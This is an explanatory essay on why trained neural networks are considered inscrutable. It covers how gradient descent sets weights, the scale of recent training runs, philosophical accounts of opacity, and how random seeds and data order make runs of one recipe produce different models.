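# Why trained neural networks are called inscrutable: the opacity of training and what it means for accountability

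## What do the makers of a neural network write, and what does training write?

A neural network is a mathematical formula that turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. The largest language models have trillions of parameters. A computer finds their values through a procedure called training, and nobody enters them by hand. Most of what people want to know about a model's behaviour depends on those values.

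An ordinary payroll program withholds a fifth of a salary because it contains a line telling the computer to do so. If the amount is wrong, a programmer can look for that line, which usually has an author and a reason. Large programs also do things that nobody intended, but the fault is still in instructions that someone can read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how neural networks differ: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

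According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), people design four parts of a neural network's training: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The architecture is the form of the network's formula, with its parameters still blank. The task is expressed as a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The learning rule changes the parameters to reduce the loss, and people choose it together with a way of setting the parameters at the start.

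The code for a language model can fit on a few pages. *microgpt*, published in February 2026 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, implements a complete small language model in 200 lines of Python, including the code that trains and runs it. He wrote that "everything else is just efficiency", referring to the far longer programs that companies use. The data are 32,000 personal names, and the task is to predict each next letter. The network has 4,192 parameters and trains for 1,000 steps, with one name per step, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the post.

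Over those steps the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Karpathy's model chooses among 27 tokens (26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name). If it gave each token an equal probability of 1/27, its loss would be the logarithm of 27, or about 3.3. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to equal probabilities among about eleven tokens. So the trained network has learned a good deal about which letters tend to follow which in names, and all of that information is in the 4,192 numbers rather than the 200 lines of code.

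### One step of training

The usual learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter rises slightly. If the gradient is positive, raising the parameter makes the loss worse, so the rule lowers it; if the gradient is negative, the rule raises it. For every parameter the computer calculates

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

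where the learning rate is a number, chosen by people, that sets the size of the step.

The smallest possible network, y = wx, has a single parameter, w. Suppose w starts at 0 and the only training example has x = 1 and a correct y of 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)². At the start, the network outputs 0 instead of 1, so the loss is 0.5. The gradient is (wx − y) × x = (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new weight is 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.125. A second step moves w to 0.75, a third moves it to 0.875, and further steps bring it as close to 1 as desired.

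The right answer here is w = 1, but no one entered it as a weight. People supplied the form y = wx, the example, the loss, the starting point and the learning rate, and training computed the weight from these. With a learning rate of 2, the same procedure would move w back and forth between 0 and 2 forever, never reaching 1.

The step is well understood, and a large model repeats it with only modest changes. The computer uses the chain rule of calculus to work out the gradients of all parameters in one backward pass through the formula, and averages them over a batch of many examples before each update. Most developers also use a refined version of the rule. A common one is AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients, uses them to scale the step, and shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. The larger difference is that the gradient for any one weight in a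 deep network depends on the current values of a great many other weights, all of which are changing too, whereas in y = wx it depends only on that weight and one example.

A large network also cannot start with every weight at zero. Units that start identical would receive identical updates and stay identical, so the program gives the weights small random values. It usually shuffles the data as well. The computer generates these "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, an annotated version of Karpathy's program, points out that the program sets the seed to 42. The seed is an unusual design choice because people choose it without predicting its effect, even though a different seed leads to different weights.

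### From text prediction to an assistant

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document, but that doesn't always make it helpful. Given a question, it may well write more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant.

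Supervised fine-tuning keeps much the same loss and learning rule, but the text now consists of example answers that demonstrate the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own attempts. A program that runs tests, another model, or a person scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Here people specify a good answer only through the task and the scoring method. They need not have written the answer, and they may not know in advance how a successful attempt will work.

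Developers choose data and rewards to encourage some behaviours and discourage others. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes reinforcement learning devoted partly to abstention, meaning that the model declines when it should not answer. In an ordinary program, a programmer would write the condition for abstaining. The K2 team instead wrote tasks and a way of scoring them, and training set the weights that determine when the model abstains.

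### The size of a current run

*K2-Horizon* is also a good example of what a large training run involves, because its makers have published far more about it than most developers do. The biggest of the six models has 379 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it uses only some of its parameters, about 24 billion, for each token. The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. The model went from random numbers to its finished form as follows.

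| Stage | What people supplied | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, much of it machine-generated | 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps |
| Mid-training | More carefully selected data, longer documents, records of software agents at work | 1.9 trillion tokens in 57,000 steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, simulated environments and scoring methods in five domains | Five separate expert models; 4.7 days |
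| Merging | A method for combining the five experts' weights | A few minutes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations aimed at the remaining gaps | About 330 billion tokens; 8.6 days |

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on better data, though not every developer treats it as a separate stage. Here it also increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

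Each pretraining step used a batch of 33.5 million tokens and then changed the weights once. The peak learning rate was 0.00014, so the individual changes were small. With 379 billion parameters and 450,000 steps, pretraining alone made about 170 quadrillion separate adjustments. The loss averaged 0.98 over the last thousand steps, which is what the model would get by giving the correct next token a probability of about 38 percent every time. Giving equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary would produce a loss of about 12.4.

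People made many decisions, often after trying the alternatives on small models. To settle the batch size, the team trained small networks with two candidate sizes and nine learning rates for each, then halved the batch it had planned for the big model. Such decisions concern the whole run, not what any individual weight should be. This is clearest in the merging stage, where the team combined five sets of several hundred billion weights in minutes and tested the result to see what it could do. People also produced only part of the data, since about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining text are synthetic.

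Other recent models are larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek trained most of the parameters with a different learning rule, Muon. It also began post-training with separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, but combined them by distillation, in which one model learns to match the output probabilities of several others. The model card of *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token. The developers of the leading closed models mostly do not publish such figures.

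### What a developer can record

Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." The developer has the architecture, the data, the loss and the learning rule, and can record every weight, every gradient and every intermediate value inside the network at any step. Developers wrote the system's rules before it existed, so they don't have to infer them from observations, as an economist or a biologist would. Simon and colleagues see complexity, not opacity, as the obstacle to a theory of deep learning, meaning that the parts are all in plain view but their interaction is very hard to follow.

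It seems right that the makers of a neural network can record its training, but in practice they record only part of it. Saving the weights of the largest K2 model after every pretraining step, at 758 gigabytes a time, would take about 340 million gigabytes, and no one does that. The *K2-Horizon* team logged the loss at every step and saved a checkpoint, a full copy of the state of training, about every 250 steps. It deleted most of the older checkpoints, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. The team has released 380 checkpoints across the six models, along with the training logs, the code and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data.

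The logs are detailed enough to reconstruct individual mishaps. Near step 199,555 of the first pretraining phase, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The engineers got past those by rolling back once more. Across the two pretraining phases, they returned the run to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, and the logs still include the abandoned stretches as well as the steps that led to the finished model.

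A developer who has no saved copy of the model from some point in training can often recreate it by starting from the last checkpoint before that point and running the same data through again. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of language models built for research, lets outsiders do this too. It includes 386 full training states, any of which a researcher can resume, and code that regenerates the data behind any step. An exact replay takes extra work. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and the many processors in a large run do not always add in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that keeps the order fixed, intended to make training reproducible to the last bit. DeepSeek's engineers wanted this partly to track down the numerical causes of loss spikes.

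Developers often publish less about a model than they can record. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents another fully open model, notes that most models with public weights have training data and complete recipes that are undisclosed or only partly documented. For closed models, the weights are not public either. The public lacks this information because companies have decided not to publish it, and they could release it at any time. But even a developer that has every number a training run produced, and the exact rule that produced each one from the last, can still have no explanation of what the numbers do.

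## What do practitioners mean when they call a trained model inscrutable?

In November 2023 Karpathy published *Intro to Large Language Models*, a talk for a general audience. His example was Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that anyone could download as a 140-gigabyte file and run with about 500 lines of code. He explained that researchers know every mathematical operation in such a network and how to adjust its parameters so that it predicts text better. But they do not know "what these 100 billion parameters are doing", according to a machine transcript of the talk, Fafadalilian's *Andrej_Karpathy_voice / output.txt*. He told viewers to think of language models as "mostly inscrutable artifacts", unlike cars, in which engineers understand every part.

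He added that researchers mostly treat the models as "empirical artifacts", supplying inputs, measuring the outputs and seeing how often the models work. He found it strange that in one such test GPT-4, the best model of the time, correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but said it didn't know when a user asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Whatever the weights held about this family, a user could not look it up from either name, as they could with a database entry.

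Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, made a similar admission in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, its makers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses some words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He credited his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compared training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow, but its exact shape is impossible to predict and hard to explain even afterwards. The comparison fits the division of labour between people and training quite well, but it is misleading in one respect, because a developer can read every weight in a model, which a gardener cannot do with the cells of a plant.

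Neither Karpathy nor Amodei thought trained models would always be inscrutable. Karpathy mentioned a young field, interpretability, that could explain the parts of a network "to some extent", and Amodei bet that within five to ten years it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

### What was learned, how, and what the model will do

These statements mix several things that a person might not know about a model. Karpathy's remark about the parameters concerns what the network learned, meaning what its weights compute and which patterns in the data they rely on. The plant comparison is partly about how the network learned, meaning how the training data led to these weights and not others. Amodei also wrote that makers "cannot meaningfully predict" unintended harmful behaviours, which is a claim about what the model will do.

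A developer can know one of these without the others. By running a model with the random choice of tokens fixed, a developer can find out exactly what it will output for a given input without knowing how it works. Predicting its behaviour on the countless inputs that nobody has tried is harder. Karpathy said that one can measure whether a model works "and with what probability", and such measurements support reasonable forecasts for inputs similar to the ones tested. They are much weaker support for ruling out a rare and harmful response, which was Amodei's concern. Calling a model "unpredictable" without further detail obscures this difference.

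We know all three for the one-parameter network y = wx, whose weight started at 0 and moved towards 1. The network returns its input nearly unchanged, three lines of arithmetic show how training produced the weight, and anyone can predict the output for an input of 50. Philosophers have tried to say exactly what is missing for a large network.

### Opaque to whom?

The most widely cited definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning those that matter for knowing or justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque to that person if knowing them all is impossible for the kind of being the person is.

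On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and someone trying to know it. Humphreys pointed out that the same step in a proof may be essential to the justification for one mathematician and too trivial to mention for another. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds that much of the disagreement about AI arises because some writers treat opacity as a property of the system, while others mean the situation of particular people with particular abilities and interests. A statement that a model is opaque is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who lacks knowledge of the model and what they don't know about it.

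Humphreys's history also casts doubt on Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Humphreys dated the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods, which calculate by random sampling, on electronic computers. From then on, no one could fully check some parts of the path from theory to result. Physicists used such simulations anyway, as a March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber notes, and Humphreys saw that neural networks might raise the same questions. Simulations do differ from neural networks, because a person writes down the model of the world that the computer then works through.

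Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a person could see every step of a large program's computation and still not know how much each step contributed or how the steps together produced the result. This is a reply to Humphreys, who suggested at one point that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Creel also points out that nobody would live long enough to finish examining a large program this way. The biggest K2 model uses about 24 billion parameters for each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need some 760 years to work out a single token by hand.

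This second objection seems to be the important one, because it means that a full list of the steps is not by itself an explanation, however much time the reader has. It also shows how much the definition depends on what counts as "epistemically relevant". If every multiplication is relevant, a large language model is essentially opaque to any unaided human, and no research will change that. But if a few thousand well-chosen facts about the network would be enough for some purpose, the model is opaque for that purpose only until someone finds them.

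### Secrecy is a separate problem

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, separated three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is that companies and governments keep their systems secret. The second is that most people lack the training to read code. The third, in words Creel quotes from her, is a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Training sets huge numbers of values in whatever combination lowers the loss, whether or not a person could put that combination into words.

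Publication or a court order can end secrecy, and education or a hired expert can make up for illiteracy, but none of these does much about the mismatch in scale. A specialist who downloads everything the K2 developers released still cannot say what most of the weights do. When Karpathy called language models inscrutable, his example was also a model with public weights.

In practice people often confuse the two problems, which a company may find convenient. The company may be right that nobody can explain what the weights do, but that does not answer someone who asks which data it used, what tests it ran or what it changed after a complaint. The company knows these things or could look them up. Secrecy also makes the technical problem harder for outside researchers, who cannot study weights and checkpoints they do not have.

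### Levels of a system

Creel looks only at what skilled people with full access to a program may still not know about it. She divides this knowledge into three levels, and having one does not guarantee having another. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

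Her examples mostly come from ordinary scientific software, which shows that hand-written code can be opaque too. Cosmologists discovered errors in two standard software packages only when they ran the same calculation in both and compared the answers. This was a failure of structural transparency. In another example, cosmic rays flip single bits in the memory of telescopes carried by balloons. Reading the program would not reveal this fault, because it occurs only during the run.

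Creel adds that, for neural networks, "the algorithm" can mean either the procedure that guides learning or the procedure that the network has learned. Gradient descent is a procedure of the first kind, and engineers know it well. They lack functional transparency about the second kind, which is what the finished weights do with an input, even though they can have good transparency at the level of the run. The K2 team could trace its loss spikes to particular steps, but this did not tell the team what determines when the finished model abstains.

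In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, Boge (2022) distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has picked up on in the data. He considers how-opacity much like the opacity of simulations and what-opacity peculiar to deep learning.

His main evidence comes from particle physics. In a 2014 benchmark by Baldi and colleagues, a deep network had to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a particle of interest from those that did not. Other methods did much better when physicists gave them quantities worked out by hand, such as the mass of a decayed particle. The deep network outperformed them using only the raw measurements and gained little from the extra quantities, so it had apparently found equivalents by itself.

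To find out what such a network uses, Chang and colleagues (2018) adjusted the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried any information, then measured how much worse the network performed. In one version of the problem, removing the mass left the network unable to tell the two sorts of collision apart. In another, it kept some ability until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the particles' angles. They learned what the network relied on without following its training. Boge also cites Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), who tracked how information moved through a network's layers during training, an analysis that did not depend on what the data stood for. Boge concludes that the two dimensions are independent, since researchers can investigate each with variables that play no role in the other.

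The particle studies had an advantage, as Boge points out, because the data were simulated and the physicists already had a list of quantities to remove. When a network finds something new, researchers may not know which quantities to list. A language model trained on trillions of tokens is probably an even harder case, because nobody has a short list of the quantities that matter in text.

### Which feature of a network makes it opaque?

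None of these definitions identifies the cause of the opacity. Søgaard (2024) looks for it in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, starting with two definitions of his own. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say, on inspection, how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. He compares the two kinds of explanation to a doctor justifying a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

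Writers have blamed opacity on five properties that neural networks typically have. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone finds easy to understand and asking whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a network to see whether the network becomes clear would fail if opacity had more than one cause, just as shortening a book's sentences won't make it easy to read if its topic is also hard.

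He uses two such models. A decision tree is a set of nested if–else questions, such as "Is it red? If so, is it a cylinder?" A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each class of the training data and combines the resulting probabilities. A person can work through a small version of either by hand.

| Property | What the test turns up | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
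|---|---|---|---|
| Size: a great many parameters | Nobody can keep track of a tree with millions of branches | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a sliding scale | Naive Bayes already works with probabilities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: effects that are not simply proportional | Decision trees are already nonlinear | No | No |
| Instrumentality: hidden variables without a fixed meaning | A small tree stays clear if one question concerns a computed quantity, such as volume times density | No | No |
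| Incrementality: updates from small batches, in an order that matters | Order-sensitive learning hides which examples shaped a parameter | No | Yes |

Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a network inscrutable, according to Søgaard, though nonlinear functions have a reputation for difficulty. The most common one in neural networks is a rule with a threshold, like an income tax that starts above a certain salary. Søgaard chains two such rules. The first replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15. The chain returns x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30. This takes only a moment to work out, but a chain of thousands of rules would be mysterious, which Søgaard attributes to its size.

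Søgaard attributes training-opacity to incremental training, not to size. Even a gigantic naive Bayes classifier is not training-opaque, because each of its parameters is a count that anyone can check. The final weights of a perceptron, an early single-layer network, can depend on the order in which it sees its examples, as can those of a modern network. ID5R, a method for building decision trees, is an exception that supports his explanation. It takes examples one at a time but is guaranteed to end with the same tree whatever their order, and Søgaard does not count it as training-opaque.

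Training history makes no difference to inference-opacity. A network's random starting weights could, by an extremely unlikely accident, be identical to the weights of a fully trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, even though one had never been trained on any data.

### Does the argument hold?

The claim about size depends on the phrase "in general". A decision tree with a billion endpoints can reach any of them through 30 yes-or-no questions, because 2³⁰ is a little over a billion. Nobody could take in the whole tree, but an expert could read out the 30 answers that led to any single decision, and that explanation might satisfy a bank customer. Creel warns against letting an explanation of one path stand in for an explanation of the whole. Søgaard is right that the big tree is opaque by that standard, but it is not opaque by the standard that matters to the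 customer. A large language model has no such short path, since every token involves billions of weights at once. Opacity therefore depends on how many parameters take part in each decision as well as on how many the model has.

Søgaard considers a similar objection, that networks are opaque because they have all five properties together. He replies that many networks lack at least one of them. Some have no nonlinear steps, and others use only two-valued weights. He also points to online random forests, collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of data. They combine hidden variables with incremental training, but small ones are still easy to follow. He has found no small, inference-opaque model in the literature, and he proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He acknowledges that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient cause.

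The reply is evidence against the idea that the other properties could make a small model opaque. It is weaker evidence that they are harmless in a large one, where they may determine how opaque the model is and how much anyone can do about it. The hypothesis is also harder to refute than it looks, because Søgaard uses "size" to mean the number of parameters, the length of a chain of calculations or the number of variables in a combination. Most apparent counterexamples will be large in at least one of these senses.

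His account of training-opacity has a more definite gap, because training can be incremental and depend on the order of the examples without being opaque. Take the network y = wx again, with a learning rate of 0.5, a starting weight of 0, and two contradictory examples: for x = 1, one gives the correct y as 1 and the other as 0. Each step moves the weight halfway to the current example's y. If the 1 comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the 0 comes first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Anyone who knows the order can explain the final weight completely.

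Søgaard's example, a network with two parameters, is opaque partly because he assumes that nobody kept the order of the data. Developers can keep it, and some do. He grants elsewhere in the paper that what led a network to its function is accessible when the training history is available. But access to the history of a real training run does not amount to an explanation, again because there is too much of it. He estimates that a summary of the history must cover at least *m* × *n*² interactions for *m* batches and *n* parameters, since parameters affect one another. For the pretraining of the largest K2 model, that is a 29-digit number. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the history matters because training is sensitive to the order of the data, and that the history is opaque because records are lost or it is too long.

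Even with these corrections, the argument implies that if quantity is the main obstacle, rounding off the weights or straightening the curves in the formula will not make a network understandable. Researchers can sometimes delete 95% of the parameters with only a small drop in performance, but, as Søgaard notes, this still leaves 50,000 out of a million. A much smaller description must leave things out, and the shorter it gets, the less faithful it tends to be.

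### Complexity or opacity

Simon and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, but by opacity they mean that something is hidden. Søgaard also thinks that nothing is hidden. He writes that what happens inside a network is not inaccessible but "too complex", and he calls that condition opacity. Simon and colleagues themselves describe deep learning as "famously a black-box learning method" and the "most inscrutable" in the field, and they write that its mysteries are arguably deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago. The two sides therefore hardly differ on the facts, since both hold that the numbers are available but the explanation is missing.

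*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) collects the complaints of working scientists, such as the difficulty of predicting a model's outputs, and treats them as symptoms in a medical diagnosis. Beisbart concludes that opacity in Humphreys's sense is one cause among several. Another is that researchers lack informative descriptions of models at a higher level than the individual calculations. He leaves open whether "opacity" should be an umbrella term for all the difficulties or the name of one especially important cause.

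The substantive disagreement is about the missing higher-level descriptions. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", with no sign of where to find the temperature or the turbulence. A developer with a complete log of a training run is in much the same position. Physicists found the right concepts for water, and Simon and colleagues expect researchers to do the same for training, because they think the complexity conceals regularities. Someone who regards large networks as essentially opaque has reason to doubt that such concepts will ever cover everything that matters.

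Simon and colleagues, however, want a theory that mainly describes coarse averages. They compare it to physics and leave the study of mechanisms inside particular models to interpretability, which they compare to biology. Their theory could succeed completely, letting engineers predict how a planned model's loss will fall, without explaining why the finished model gave a particular customer a wrong answer.

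## Why can the same recipe produce different models?

If the K2 team retrained its largest model with the same code, data and settings but a different random seed, almost every weight would come out different. It is harder to say whether the new model would also behave differently. If a second run would have produced the same behaviour, the cause lies somewhere in the recipe; otherwise, the recipe alone can't explain the behaviour, however well anyone understands it.

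### Order and starting point

Søgaard bases his account of training-opacity on the order of the examples, which affects the final weight even in the one-parameter network y = wx. Suppose w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and x is always 1. Training on a target of 1 and then 3 moves w to 0.5 and then to 1.75. Reversing the order moves w to 1.5 and then to 1.25, because the later example has more influence.

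Repeating the pair of examples doesn't remove the difference. After many passes, w ends each pass at about 2.33 in one order and 1.67 in the other, while the average loss is lowest at 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, these values would be about 2.05 and 1.95. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which limits this effect.

Runs can also differ because they start from different weights, and a lower learning rate doesn't prevent this. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, the input (1, 1) with a target of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Both weights have the same gradient, so training moves them by equal amounts and never changes the difference between them. From a start of (0, 0), one step with a learning rate of 0.5 takes the weights to (1, 1). From (2, −2), the same step takes them to (3, −1). The loss is now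 zero in both cases, so further training would change nothing. But on the new input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 3.

Testing could easily miss this, because the two models agree whenever the two inputs are equal, as they are in the training data. On the input (5, 5), for example, both answer 10. The data and the loss allow several models, and something incidental, here the starting point, determines which one training reaches. Researchers call this underspecification. Only a further example with unequal inputs would distinguish between the two models.

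### How small a difference is enough?

In a real network, a tiny accident can change the result of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a small image classifier, copied it, altered the copy slightly and then trained both on the same data in the same order. They measured the loss at points on a straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises in the middle, the runs have settled in separate low-loss regions. Altering a single weight at the start of training was enough to separate them. The same small alterations had much less effect once training was 0.5 percent complete, and after the halfway point only very large alterations had any effect.

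Two networks can contain the same units in a different order, which would make the networks look more different than they are when their weights are compared. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the units, but the runs still differed. They concluded that the networks probably computed different functions, though a better matching method might change that conclusion.

These results suggest that the order of additions, which DeepSeek's engineers took care to keep constant, can matter a good deal. Early in training, a difference in the last digits of a sum may be enough to make two runs with the same seed diverge. Pretrained networks are generally far more stable, so fine-tuning tends to be less sensitive to such differences. But Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning, and they could only speculate about why.

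### Fifty runs of one recipe

The best public evidence on language models comes from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the same 300-billion-token collection of text. The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled into batches.

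Changing either the starting weights or the data order is enough to produce a different result. With 300-million-parameter models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These deviations are small, so the loss itself was highly repeatable.

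Accuracy on standard tests was also similar across the Pythia seeds at each size. Van der Wal and colleagues tested how well they could recover seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the numbers inside the models. This information became recoverable at about the same point in training regardless of the seed, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

The models agreed less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On multiple-choice science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5. If a test has four options and each model spreads its answers evenly among them, a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same option about 62 percent of the time. Two seeds can therefore produce models that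 have nearly the same score but get different questions wrong. The researchers suspect that the models all began by favouring the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably did not reflect shared knowledge.

Two of the fifty runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. Their loss spiked, as it did in the K2 run, and their accuracy dropped sharply. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and spread, became unusual long before their test scores did. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to reliably predict a run's final score, which limits the use of these statistics as an early warning.

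### Four phases

Test scores only show which answer a model prefers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared all the probabilities that Pythia models assigned to the next token, using five seeds per model size and 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on. It measured the difference between seeds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. This divergence rose and fell in four phases during training.

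| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Give all tokens nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Match how common each token is, mostly ignoring context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to use context, in different ways |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly, at least in larger models | Make better use of long contexts |

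The loss fell throughout, so each model kept getting better at predicting text even during the phase in which the models grew apart. During the last phase, larger models became similar again faster than smaller ones. The smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had been at the start, when their weights were random.

Models trained from different seeds also came to make similar predictions for common words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but much less so for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the exact boundaries of the early phases may not carry over to other recipes, because they fall in a period when the learning rate was still rising from near zero. The effect of size suggests that larger models may be more repeatable,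 but it was measured in models about a thousand times smaller than the largest K2 model.

### When the data fit more than one rule

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, produced a linguistic version of the two-weight example. They trained small language models on artificial English, and one of the tasks was to turn statements into questions. Every training example of this task fit two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the first auxiliary verb. The rules differ on a sentence such as "The dog that can swim will bark", where the first gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the second gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

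The remaining training sentences could favour either rule. When 90 percent of them favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 seeds of a six-layer model followed it every time on the test sentences, but some never did. Even when all of them favoured it, some seeds still learned the wrong rule. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent, which suggests that they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Extra capacity made each model more consistent but did not ensure that they all learned the same rule.

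In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last layers of a pretrained 500-million-parameter model with random weights, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, one group of models scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while another scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. The training loss showed no such split, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have known which kind of model a run was producing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably learned the format from the same mixture.

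Averages can also hide differences in social bias between seeds. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on sentence pairs in which one sentence expressed a stereotype. The share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype varied by only 3.94 percentage points between seeds overall, but by 19.44 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. Some of that range may not reflect real differences in bias. The ten seeds include van der Wal's two outliers, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small or badly made bias tests account for much of the variation in their own results. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues also found that the seeds with the most balanced scores on one benchmark were not the most balanced on another, so a developer probably can't remove bias by choosing a particular seed.

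### Do separate runs learn the same thing inside?

Models that answer some questions differently may still organise information in similar ways. Researchers study this through representations, the lists of numbers a network computes for an input on the way to its output. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Simon and colleagues count such shared representations among their evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible.

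Two networks could represent the same relations with different individual numbers, just as rotating a map changes every coordinate but keeps all the distances the same. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit in one Pythia model with the most similar unit in a copy trained from another seed. The matched units had an average correlation of 0.30 on new sentences, where 1 would be perfect. The average over all the pairs of models they compared was 0.27, and random rotation lowered it to 0.25. Individual units are therefore not completely arbitrary, but an explanation of what a unit does in one run is unlikely to hold for its closest match in another.

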